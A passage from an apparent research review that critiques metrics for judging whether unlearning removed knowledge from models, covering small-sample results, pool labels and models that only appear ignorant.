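The 6% also represents only one question. The retrained model answered 82 of the 100 correctly in the original order, and 6% of the remaining 18 is one. With one success in 18, the true rate could be as high as 27%. The result comes from one model and one random seed, and on MMBench the shares were 9% and 7%. It is plausible that unlearning sometimes suppresses an answer only in the layout used for unlearning, but this experiment is weak evidence of how often that happens.

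### What the pools leave out

It is easier to distinguish models that trained on some data from models that didn't than to judge a model that has been altered to look ignorant. None of the models trained on the facts had learned to refuse, avoid the right answer or repeat "always". A metric could therefore separate the two pools perfectly and still score all three behaviours as forgetting.

In the "historical fiction" example, the logit lens and the patching score separate the pools about equally well, with 0.93 and 0.97, but those results didn't predict how much the two metrics would disagree about the model trained to say that it doesn't know. For that model, erasure is 0.80 by the logit lens and 0.21 by the patching score.

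The robustness tests use real unlearned models, but nobody knows in advance which of them have forgotten the subject. Each metric is also tested only on the models that it classes as having forgotten, so a strict metric and a lenient one are judged on different sets of models.

Researchers could add models that look ignorant but are known not to be, such as Gao and colleagues' image classifiers, in which only the head changed. They could also add the opposite case, such as a retrained model that has learned to refuse questions about the missing authors. A good metric should count the classifiers as knowing the subject and the retrained model as ignorant of it.

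Even the labels of the two pools are uncertain, because they record what a model trained on, not what it learned. MLLMU and the rotated options show that a model can train on a fact and learn little more than the layout of a question.

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models fine-tuned on invented facts. Both text audits use the same one-billion-parameter model and the same 20 authors. Khan and colleagues used real questions, but their models also learned them by fine-tuning, which changed only about 0.1% of the parameters. Researchers could use the Hubble models to test metrics on knowledge from pretraining, because Wei and colleagues recorded how many times each inserted text appeared. None of these audits includes ZRF, so the evidence for its reliability is still limited to the few comparisons with retrained models that its inventors published.
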